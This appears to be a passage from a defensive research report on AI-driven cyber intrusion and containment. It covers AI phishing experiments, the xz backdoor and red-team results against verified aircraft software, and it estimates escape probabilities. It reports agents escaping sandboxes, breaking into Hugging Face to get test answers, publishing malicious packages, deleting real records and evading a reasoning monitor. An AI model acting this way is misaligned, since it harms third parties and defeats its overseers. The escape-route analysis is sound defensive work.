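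That change shouldn't affect the figure for exploits, and slower repairs make a real rise plausible. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time to fix one grew from 32 days to 43. Exploits have ranked first in Mandiant's cases for six years, so its ranking adds little evidence of a recent jump. Both datasets end before Mythos Preview and later models made exploits much cheaper to write, so the share may have risen further in 2026.

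Even so, memory safety would prevent only a small share of these breaches at the first step. If about a third of exploited vulnerabilities are memory errors, as in MITRE's and Google's counts, about a tenth of breaches begin with one. This estimate is rough because attackers can use a single vulnerability against hundreds of organisations. It may be too high, since two of the three vulnerabilities Mandiant saw most often in 2025, one in SAP's business software and one in Oracle's, were failures to check who was making a request. But an attacker who starts with a stolen password may still need a memory error later to gain control of a machine.

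### How well AI deceives people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on personalised phishing. The researchers sent test emails to 7,741 staff at a German university during regular security training. For 3,310 of them, a set of small AI models searched the web for the person's email address, wrote a short profile and used it to write an email. A researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

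| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. The effect is probably smaller, because most people who received a generic email had no public information online and may differ from people who had some. Among staff with public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, which suggests that personalisation multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. The click rate for hand-written emails is based on only 24 clicks, so the true figure could be from about 17% to 34%.

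The AI's 10% probably still understates what a capable attacker could achieve. The university had warned staff that test emails were coming, and the largest models used had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The attack cost about three cents per email. The researchers switched off the university's spam filter for the experiment, but when they tested it separately, it flagged one of 3,949 emails.

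In a smaller experiment, people clicked on phishing emails written by AI as often as on those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI emails could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 70%. These figures first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), so they describe models that are now two years old.

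AI has become better at phishing since the first tests. SecurityWeek reports results from Hoxhunt in which AI-written phishing was 31% less effective than human experts' phishing in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells security training, so it benefits if customers worry about AI, but the improvement it reports is consistent with the other evidence.

Phone scams are harder to study ethically. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts, then say whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a call that seemed to come from a relative in distress. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones. The percentages include people who were undecided, and what people say in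 a survey may differ from what they do on a real call.

The same study estimates that phone scams lose money if the callers earn American wages, but that several AI models could run them at a profit. That matters because calls seem to work better than emails. In the phishing simulations that Verizon analysed, the median success rate by phone and text message was 40% higher than by email.

An AI can also spend days building trust before it asks for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers chatted by text for a week with two partners, a human and an AI, believing that both were human. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The sample is tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours' training rather than practised criminals.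 But the volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

### A two-year deception

XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was a volunteer with too little time. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. In 2022, complaints about slow progress began to arrive from two other accounts, including one that said nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered one complaint by saying that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. The security site Securelist treats all three accounts as fake identities used together to bring about a handover.

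The Intercept (2024) reports that Jia Tan became co-maintainer of XZ Utils and could then add code without anyone's approval. In 2024, new releases contained a hidden way into servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Freund exposed it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) after noticing that logins were using an unusual amount of processor time.

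A memory-safe language would not have prevented the xz backdoor. Jia Tan had permission to change the program and wrote the malicious code deliberately, and Rust's compiler does not check whether code is malicious. Requiring a proof that the released program only compressed and decompressed data would have exposed the backdoor, but only if someone other than Jia Tan had controlled the specification and checked the proof against the released files. Compartments could have limited the damage, because a compression library does not need access to logins.

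Nobody has shown that an AI was involved. Such cases may be rare because two years of work under several names takes people a lot of effort. An AI could run many of these identities at once, in many projects, and the experiment with chat partners suggests that it could make them likeable. It is unknown whether an AI could keep up the deception for two years.

### What protects accounts and staff

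Passkeys and hardware keys are the strongest defence against stolen passwords. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone or computer, and a hardware key stores one on a small separate device. To log in, the device signs a message from the website, but only if the site's address is the one where the user registered. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't get a valid signature, however convincing it looks. When three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page in 2022, the company said that its hardware keys kept the attackers out.

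That was one attack on one company, but the way the keys work gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Attackers therefore use methods that the keys don't block. Mandiant describes a group that phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked staff to reset passwords and change the settings for the second login step. Another group phoned people and persuaded them to connect a malicious version of a legitimate program to their company's data. The employees were properly logged in when they approved the connection. A hardware key also can't protect a token that malware copies after login.

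Many organisations haven't closed even the simpler gaps. Verizon looked at suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked a second login step or had a badly secured one, and found that only 23% had fixed every case.

**Short-lived credentials** expire after minutes or hours, so a leaked token stops working by the next day. Mandiant recommends time limits on administrators' rights but doesn't report how many intrusions they prevent. Its other figures suggest that expiry would help against long intrusions. An intruder who stays for 122 days would have to obtain new credentials repeatedly, and each attempt could be detected. But when one criminal group passes access to another, the median delay is now 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An AI could act just as quickly, well within the life of a one-hour token. A working AI agent also receives new tokens automatically, so expiry limits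 it only if someone decides each time whether to renew them.

**Approval by two people** addresses the weakness that Jia Tan exploited. If a deception fools each approver 10% of the time and they decide independently, it fools both only 1% of the time. If the second approver trusts the first, the figure stays near 10%. Where AI agents review code, two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two approvers. The approvers also have to examine the packaged release files. Freund found that part of the XZ backdoor was only in those files, so someone who reviewed the project's shared source code would have missed it. The XZ case shows what can happen without a second approver, but it doesn't measure how often a second approver would catch an attack.

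An engineer who sees 200 approval requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It therefore makes sense for operators to reserve double approval for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software or granting new permissions.

**Narrow permissions** limit the harm after every other defence has failed. Czybik and colleagues consider such technical limits the most reliable protection against phishing, because some people will always click the link. The same applies to agents. An assistant that fixes bugs in one project needs access to that project's code, but not to the company's email or to every token on the developer's machine.

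In practice, people set permissions badly and correct them slowly. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. Even correctly set permissions must let an agent do its job. An agent that manages the restaurant's bookings must be able to cancel them, so it could cancel all of them on a Saturday evening. A cap of ten cancellations an hour would reduce that harm without making the agent useless.

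Training staff is the most common defence, but the evidence for it is the least consistent. Czybik and colleagues cite some studies that found it effective and others that found little effect. At their university, click rates on generic emails fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4%, which may reflect training or more people being on holiday. AI can also help filter email. In the 101-person study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms, although an attacker could rewrite each email until a similar model accepted it.

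### Whom the AI can reach

If 10% of people click on a deceptive message and a tenth of those enter a password, one message in a hundred succeeds. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^*n*.

An outside attacker can write to almost anyone. Sending 300 messages would cost $9 at the German experiment's price and give a 95% chance of at least one success. If one company is too careful, the attacker can try its suppliers. Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches. Hardware keys help most against this attacker, because it starts without an account and usually wants someone else's.

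An agent with access can reach fewer people, but they have reason to trust it. Human attackers who take over a work account exploit the same trust. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) traced phishing from hijacked accounts to 101,276 recipients, 41,740 of them in the account owner's organisation. The researchers estimated that such emails fooled few employees, which would explain why the attackers sent so many. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that, at a large university, AI-written emails of this kind worked about as well as human-written ones.

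The agent may be able to gain more access without lying about who it is. It can tell a colleague that it needs another folder to finish a task, which is an ordinary request and may be true. Hardware keys don't help against this, so the main protection is a rule that colleagues can't extend an agent's permissions on their own.

A confined system may be able to reach only the two or three people who read its output. They know they are dealing with an AI, whereas the email and chat experiments concealed this, so the system may succeed less often with them than the AI did in those experiments. But people who know this can still be influenced. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did, although the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. However, changing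 someone's opinion is much easier than getting an engineer to break a security rule.

With three readers and one attempt on each, the chance of success in the example is 3%. But if each reader has 100 conversations with the AI, the AI has 300 attempts, as many as the outside attacker with $9. The attempts would not be independent, since a reader who notices one can report it and the operator can shut the system down. An operator should therefore limit both how much the AI can say and who reads it, and make sure that no single reader can release the AI or widen its access.

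## What red teams and AI incidents show

Professional red teams could not break into two aircraft rebuilt with verified software, even with the source code and full control of one partition. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments run for two AI companies and into other organisations' real systems, mostly through logic errors, exposed credentials and a wrong network setting. Memory errors played only a small known part. The contrast suggests that small systems with narrow interfaces are more secure, but no public test appears to have set a leading 2026 model against a verified system.

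### DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter

The best evidence on verified software under attack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ended in 2017. Its two aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

The HACMS programme began with a red team attacking the original vehicles. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the team had six weeks with the documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It compromised the helicopter in less than an hour. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, attribute the vulnerabilities to settings and memory problems in components from other companies. The quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, and the team took control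 of the aircraft in flight.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors partly by leaving out risky features, such as arithmetic on pointers. They also proved that the quadcopter would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not get in.

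The second round came closer to the situation of a confined AI. The researchers put seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground, and divided that computer into one partition for the security-critical code and another for Linux and the camera software, which were both unverified. They gave the testers full control of the Linux partition and let them run any code there. After six weeks the testers could destroy the camera software, but they had not broken out of the partition or disturbed the flight of either aircraft.

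The team also attacked from inside the partition while the aircraft were flying. Two test pilots were on board for the helicopter test. Cofer and colleagues mention that the helicopter carries a safety pilot who can switch off the autonomous system and take over, so DARPA overstates the risk a little when it describes the test as a sign that the agency would risk the pilots' lives on the software.

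The last phase tested attacks from trusted people and parts. One test simulated a maintenance worker plugging in an infected device, and another simulated a camera that arrived with malicious software installed. Neither attack could make the rebuilt helicopter leave its permitted area. Part of the protection was a verified program that overrides any command to fly outside that area, whatever the reason for it. A small separate program could enforce a limit on an AI agent's actions in the same way.

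### How far the HACMS result goes

The red team had unusually good conditions, and Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that the testers sat in on design meetings. Six weeks at 40 hours a week is 240 hours, so the rebuilt helicopter withstood attack for at least 240 times as long as the original. The attackers by then knew it well and had started with access inside it.

The engineers changed several things at once. They encrypted the radio link, divided the software into parts, replaced C code and added a verified kernel. Encryption alone would have stopped the quadcopter's original hijacking. Nobody rebuilt a third aircraft with ordinary good practice and no proofs, so the tests can't show how much the proofs contributed beyond careful design. The second round is an exception, because encryption doesn't stop an attacker who already controls a partition. The protection in that round came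 from the separation that seL4 enforced and from the code that handled messages from the camera's side.

The rebuilt aircraft were also only partly verified. The helicopter's flight computer kept an ordinary commercial operating system, which the designers accepted because the seL4 computer stood between it and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either. The red team still failed, which is encouraging for anyone who can verify only the most exposed parts of a system.

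HACMS tested the software boundary and left several other routes of attack out of scope. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues accepted that anyone can jam a radio, and that an authorised user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft. They write that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". HACMS therefore did not test hardware faults or stolen credentials, two of the main routes that remain open to an AI.

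The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, is more careful than some of the publicity. It describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack". The testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is secure when the attacker is more capable. Suppose an assessor starts with a one in two chance that a system contains a usable flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw four times in five, its failure lowers that chance to one in six. If the team would find it only two times in five, the chance is still three in eight. The HACMS testers were skilled, but they worked before 2018, and a 2026 model can search more code and combine more flaws than they could. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence that the system would resist such a model than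 that it would resist human attackers.

Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the cost of the project behind both aircraft at $18 million over four and a half years. Much of that paid for new tools that anyone can now use, and AI has since made proofs cheaper, so a similar project should cost far less today.

### The DEF CON test

In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to hack it. Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the programme for that part of the convention, said participants would get wifi access to an isolated virtual machine on the quadcopter's mission computer. As in the second HACMS round, they would start inside a partition and try to get out.

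Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that participants could do whatever they wanted to the drone's camera software, including crash it, but could not reach the part that controls the aircraft. The ground station could also restart the crashed virtual machine remotely, which is useful for confining an AI.

This test is weaker evidence than the HACMS red team's work. The village's in-person workshops ran six hours a day for two days, so each participant had at most 12 hours with a system that professionals had failed to break in six weeks. Safety rules kept the quadcopter from flying. A hacker with a valuable method of breaking seL4 would also have had little reason to reveal it at a public demonstration.

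### The 2020 hardware bug bounty

DARPA had tested secure hardware in a similar way the year before. From July to October 2020, it ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders for the flaws they found in experimental processors designed to block common kinds of software attack. A version of CHERI was among them. By DARPA's account, more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the processors and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high-severity. Most of the critical ones arose from interactions between the hardware, its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and the operating system.

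That is about 1,300 hours of work per vulnerability, or eight months of a full-time job. This is a lot of work for human attackers, but an AI that can run hundreds of copies at once could do it in an afternoon, if each copy were as productive as the bounty hunters.

The type of flaw matters more than the number. Engineers had designed the processors' checks carefully, and most of the flaws arose where one layer relied on another to behave in a certain way. seL4's recent flaws, all outside its proofs, follow the same pattern. An operator who combines a secure processor, a verified kernel and a memory-safe sandbox should expect the remaining flaws to be concentrated where these meet, and should spend testing time there.

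### Ordinary organisations

CISA's red teams attack American organisations at their request, then publish some of the results without naming the organisation. Three assessments from 2023 and 2024 show what the same kind of attacker, a team of human professionals, achieves against ordinary networks.

The testers used phishing to get into a large operator of critical infrastructure. They moved between several sites and reached computers next to the most sensitive systems. A second login step kept them out of one of those systems, and they ran out of time before getting into another. The organisation never noticed them, even when they tried to set off an alarm.

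A federal agency had left a known flaw unfixed in a web server. The testers took over that part of the network but could not move into the Windows part because they had no credentials for it. They got into the Windows part separately, by phishing. They then found an administrator's unprotected credentials, which gave them the whole Windows network and a way into a partner organisation.

At another critical infrastructure organisation, the testers got in through a program left on a server from an earlier security test. From there they took control of the central system that manages the organisation's accounts.

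None of the three intrusions began with a memory error. The testers got in through phishing, an unpatched web server and a forgotten program, then usually got further by using credentials and loose permissions. Three published cases are a small sample, and CISA probably chooses ones with useful lessons. But they are a fairer comparison with HACMS than the AI incidents are, because the attackers were human in both. Full control of one partition in HACMS didn't let the attackers reach the rest of the system, while one foothold in these networks usually gave the testers access to most of the rest. Where it didn't, they were stopped by a missing credential or a second login step.

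### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from sandboxes that had no direct internet access and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

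The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one program to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. It says its normal instructions and software can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer, but that figure describes how often a model tries, not what it can do.

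The table sorts the weaknesses that OpenAI describes, both at Hugging Face and in its own network. The counts are approximate because it isn't always clear whether to count a weakness as one flaw or several.

| Type of weakness | What went wrong, in general terms | Would memory safety have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic errors (about eight) | Services accepted a forged login, trusted data they should have checked, or acted for someone who had no right to ask | No |
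| Exposed credentials | People had left logins on public websites, many test runs shared one login, and intruders could read stored keys | No |
| Excess permissions | Some programs could do far more than their job required, including control other machines | No |
| Memory errors (two) | One service revealed data from neighbouring memory, and a Linux flaw gave agents full control of a machine | Yes |
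| Type not stated (one) | Agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox | Unknown |

The Linux flaw became public on 4 July, along with a fix, and the agents used it on 19 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, classes it as a buffer overflow, which is a spatial memory error. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities calls it an "unspecified vulnerability", so anyone who counts memory errors by the catalogue's titles would miss it. Rust's or CHERI's checks would probably have stopped the exploit, as would installing the fix within two weeks.

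The break-in at Hugging Face would probably still have happened if every program involved had been free of memory errors. Neither of the two known memory errors seems to have been essential. The agents used the Linux flaw only after the break-in, on OpenAI's own machines. The other memory error revealed some data, but the agents could also use a logic error to run code on the same servers. The flaw of unstated type could have been a memory error, but before anyone used it, agents had reached the internet through a service that OpenAI provided for them.

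The service was a shared server that OpenAI provided so its agents could get software packages from outside. It was a large commercial product with its own internet connection and many functions the agents didn't need. It runs largely on Java, which is memory-safe. The sandbox's network rules were narrow, but its security depended on everything the package server could do, which was a great deal. Agents also used the server to leave notes for one another, so one run could build on what another had found.

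A verified kernel beneath the sandbox would not have changed this, because it would still have delivered the agents' requests to the package server, as its permissions required. A verified package server might have helped if its specification had said that no request could make it contact an unapproved address. A simpler measure would have been a fixed, read-only folder of approved packages, which the agents could not have used to leave notes or fetch anything from elsewhere.

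The same agents went through all three situations in a few days. They began as a confined system, then became outside attackers once they reached the internet, using credentials that careless users had published. Inside Hugging Face they had working logins, like an agent with access. An operator who estimates the risk of a confined AI should therefore include what happens after it gets out, because the sandbox's defences don't protect the AI's next target.

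Some limits held. One agent with a stolen login could see only the machine the login came from, and the system refused its requests for more access. Agents took over a customer's program at the cloud company Modal, but Modal told OpenAI that the isolation between its customers was not compromised. It is unclear how hard the agents tried to break that isolation.

People had several chances to step in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that someone had taken over the package server, and they fixed the flaw and restarted the tests two days later. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI has since removed the package server from that environment and required a stronger sandbox for every workload. At first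 it also blocked all outgoing network traffic. Most of these changes fit the pattern in the table because they take services away from the AI instead of making those services safer.

### Anthropic's four cases

In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models did not need to escape, because a wrong setting had left an internet connection open, even though the instructions said there was none. The incidents involved four different models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

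Anthropic describes two models that caused real harm. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The other attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model stopped when it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

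No memory-safe language, secure processor or verified kernel would have closed that connection, because the software was working as configured. A proof could have covered the configuration too, if someone had written "no traffic leaves this network" into a specification and checked the live settings against it. But a much simpler test would have found the fault. Before each exercise, the operators could have tried to reach a public website from inside the sandbox and cancelled the exercise if they succeeded.

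Nobody ran such a test in time. The earliest case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 records of test runs and missed a group of runs that had also been online. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for seven months even at a company that works on AI safety, and finding out afterwards which tests it affected may take more effort than preventing the mistake.

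Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It adds that infrastructure can only be one of several layers of defense, but its own results show a weakness in another layer, monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it missed the worst of the main cases because the model had written that everything around it was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Isolation has an advantage here because a closed connection does not depend on what the model writes.

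### Small systems and large ones

| Test or incident | What the attackers faced | Where they started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS, rebuilt aircraft | Small, partly verified system with few kinds of message | Full control of one partition, with the source code | No breakout in six weeks |
| DEF CON, 2021 | The same quadcopter | A virtual machine on board | Nobody took control |
| Hardware bug bounty, 2020 | Experimental secure processors | Access to test systems | Ten vulnerabilities in over 13,000 hours |
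| CISA's three assessments | Whole organisations | Outside the network | Wide access every time |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Research network with shared services | Sandboxes without direct internet access | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's four cases | Exercises with an open connection | Sandboxes that should have been offline | Reached real systems in seven runs |

The strong results come from small systems with narrow interfaces, such as a quadcopter that has to accept a short list of commands from one ground station, while the failures come from large systems with many services, such as a company network that has to accept e-mail, run hundreds of programs and let thousands of people log in.

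The table can't show whether small size or proof matters more, because the aircraft had both. The attackers also differed, since people attacked the aircraft while AI agents attacked OpenAI's network and Hugging Face. Selective reporting exaggerates the contrast too. DARPA had good reason to publicise a system that held, whereas a sandbox that holds an AI for a year produces no incident report. AI agents may have tried and failed to leave many ordinary sandboxes.

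OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel shows how many flaws a 2026 model can find in a large system. There is no comparable evidence for small, verified systems. Anthropic has reported problems in seL4's unproved code, but that doesn't test whether a model placed in a partition can get out.

Such a test would be cheap by the standards of this field. OpenAI's budget came to about 3 cents a line when spread over Linux's 40 million lines. The same money spent on seL4, which has at most 12,000 lines, would come to at least $100 a line, more than 3,000 times as much. The testers could repeat the second HACMS round on current hardware by giving a leading model full control of a Linux partition, the source code and a month to change one file in the neighboring partition. They should allow hardware attacks, which the earlier round excluded, because a misaligned AI would not follow that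 restriction.

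## Estimating the effect in three situations

Memory-safe and verified software would probably cut a confined AI's chance of breaking out by about half. An agent with access would probably be only about a tenth less likely to get somewhere it shouldn't. These defences would prevent perhaps 2% of intrusions by an AI on the open internet today, because most systems still run old code. Some of the probabilities behind these estimates are invented, so the order of the three situations is more reliable than the numbers.

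### Multiplying along one route

A simple estimate of the effect multiplies the share of intrusions that begin with a software flaw, the share of flaws that are memory errors, the share of memory errors that the defence blocks, and the share of systems that have the defence.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that begin with a software flaw | 6% | 31% | 32% |
| Share of those flaws that are memory errors | 20% | 31% | 35% |
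| Share of memory errors blocked | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Share of systems converted | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| **Intrusions prevented** | **0.04%** | **1.7%** | **11%** |

The first row uses the figure for cloud services that SecurityWeek reports, then Verizon's for all breaches and Mandiant's for all its cases.

The 35% in the second row is the share of 2025 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to memory errors. The other two figures come from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In *Rust Won’t Save Us*, Hanley (2024) traced the causes of 41 critical entries from 2023 and January 2024, and found that about 20% were memory errors and nearly half were dangerous functions that developers had left open to anyone. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* (2026) covers all 1,612 entries up to June 2026 and finds that memory errors make up 30.7% of those with a recorded type. The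 entries without a type tend to be older, so the true share may be higher. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) gives almost the same share for the ten leading types, 32 of 104, but it uses the same catalogue, so it adds little independent support.

The 67% in the third row is Joly and colleagues' estimate for CHERI, and the 90% and 99% are the lower estimates for Rust in kernels and in ordinary systems code. The fourth row is guesswork, because nobody has measured how many of the world's exposed systems have such defences.

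The high column is an upper limit. Even if every system had the strongest of these defences, about 89% of intrusions would begin as they do now. The calculation also counts every blocked attacker as defeated, although an attacker who can't use a memory error will often try something else.

### When the attacker can choose

Suppose an AI has several routes to the same goal, and route *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ. If the routes are independent, the AI fails only when all of them fail, so the chance that at least one works is

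1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where ∏ means "multiply together for every route". The table applies this to two situations. Every probability is invented, and in both cases the defences cut the chance of success through a memory error from 0.6 to 0.06.

| Route | Agent with access | Confined system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, before and after | 0.6 → 0.06 | 0.6 → 0.06 |
| Logic errors | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Credentials | 0.5 | none |
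| People | 0.4 | left out |
| Hardware | left out | 0.05 |
| **At least one route works** | **0.94 → 0.86** | **0.70 → 0.29** |

The agent's chance of failing on every route starts at 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06. The defences raise the first factor from 0.4 to 0.94, which raises that chance to 0.14. For the confined system, the same change raises the chance from 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.30 to 0.71.

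In both cases the defences multiply the AI's chance of failure by 2.35. That makes little difference to the agent, which almost never failed without them. Removing every memory error would still leave the agent with a 0.85 chance of success and the confined system with a 0.24 chance.

Other reasonable guesses change the size of the effect but not the order of the three situations. The defences cut the confined system's overall chance by 76% if its chance through logic errors is 0.05, and by 40% if that chance is 0.4. They cut the agent's overall chance by 25% if its other three chances are each 0.2 lower, and by 2% if they are each 0.2 higher.

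The confined example leaves out the people who read the AI's output. If the AI also had a 0.3 chance of persuading one of them to help, a better sandbox would lower its overall chance of success only from 0.79 to 0.50. An operator who lets a confined AI hold long conversations with staff therefore loses much of the benefit of a better sandbox.

A cut from 0.6 to 0.06 is also optimistic for large systems. If a company's network starts with an average of seven usable memory errors, as in the earlier example, removing 90% of them still leaves a 50% chance of at least one. The agent would then succeed with a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.86 if the chance of a usable memory error fell to 0.06. For a small sandbox that starts with a 0.6 chance of at least one usable error, the same calculation gives about 0.09, which is close to 0.06.

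The formula assumes that the AI can try every route. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call this case OR and distinguish it from CHOICE, in which any one technique would be enough but the attacker can try only one. CHOICE better describes an AI that the operator will shut down after its first failed attempt. Such an AI would pick its best route, so the defences would lower the agent's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5 and the confined system's from 0.6 to 0.2. Both systems are safer than under OR, and the defences still make far more difference to the confined system.

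### What the formula gets wrong

Routes are rarely independent. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which an attacker has a 0.5 chance of completing a first step and then five ways to finish, each with a 0.5 chance. The attacker's chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48. Treating the five as separate routes, each with a chance of 0.25, gives 0.76, because it counts the first step as if the attacker could attempt it five times. Homer and colleagues found such shared steps throughout the real networks they studied. **Shared steps make the true risk lower than the formula's result.** They are also good targets for defenders, because blocking the first step in the example closes all five routes.

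Most attacks need several steps, and each one can fail. Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, describe an attacker who must take over a web server (0.2) before attacking the database behind it (0.6). The chance of reaching the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. **An assessor who enters the chance for a single step as if it were the whole route will overestimate the risk.**

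Memory safety is also more valuable than the first table implies, because intrusions take several steps and that table counts only the first. About a quarter of the entries in CISA's catalogue are flaws that an attacker can use only after gaining some access to the machine, and Aviatrix notes that these typically serve as later steps. Credentials are also used in later steps. They are the first way in for 13% of the breaches Verizon studied, but CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that they play a part in 39%. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and then needs a kernel flaw would still fail if the kernel had none.

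**Repeated attempts raise the risk.** If each attempt on a route has an independent 0.06 chance of success, 15 attempts bring the total chance back to 0.6. This applies if 0.06 is the chance that an employee falls for a message, because the AI can keep writing to other employees. If 0.06 is instead the chance that the sandbox contains a usable memory error, a sandbox without one will withstand any number of attempts. CHERI's checks, which Microsoft notes are deterministic, hold up better under repeated attempts than memory tagging does.

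**A more capable AI raises every probability at once.** If a stronger model doubled the confined system's remaining chances to 0.12, 0.4 and 0.1, its overall chance would rise from 0.29 to 0.52. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted attack by people, and in seven of them the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage they caused all contributed, and no single factor dominated. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which come from the estimates of experts and of language models playing experts. But an increase in harm is plausible, and the same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. The exception is a route that a proof has closed, because its chance stays at zero as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

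These errors partly cancel, but not equally in each situation. A confined, closely monitored AI gets few attempts and often needs several steps, so the formula probably overstates its chances. An outside attacker can try thousands of times, so the formula will badly understate its chances by counting each route only once.

### The outside attacker and old systems

An AI on the open internet can choose which organisation to attack as well as how. Suppose 90% of organisations have converted their systems, and the AI examines 20 at random. The chance that at least one of them still runs old software is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If 99% have converted, the AI needs to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Conversion on this scale would hardly hinder an AI that only wants money or computing power and will take it from any organisation.

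Old systems also stay in use for a long time. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) covers 884 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and about 13% of them had been public for more than four years. Aviatrix found that 4.6% of the entries in CISA's catalogue had been public for at least ten years when CISA added them. Aviatrix's figure overstates how often attackers turn to old flaws, because CISA spent much of 2022 adding vulnerabilities from earlier years, but VulnCheck's doesn't have this problem.

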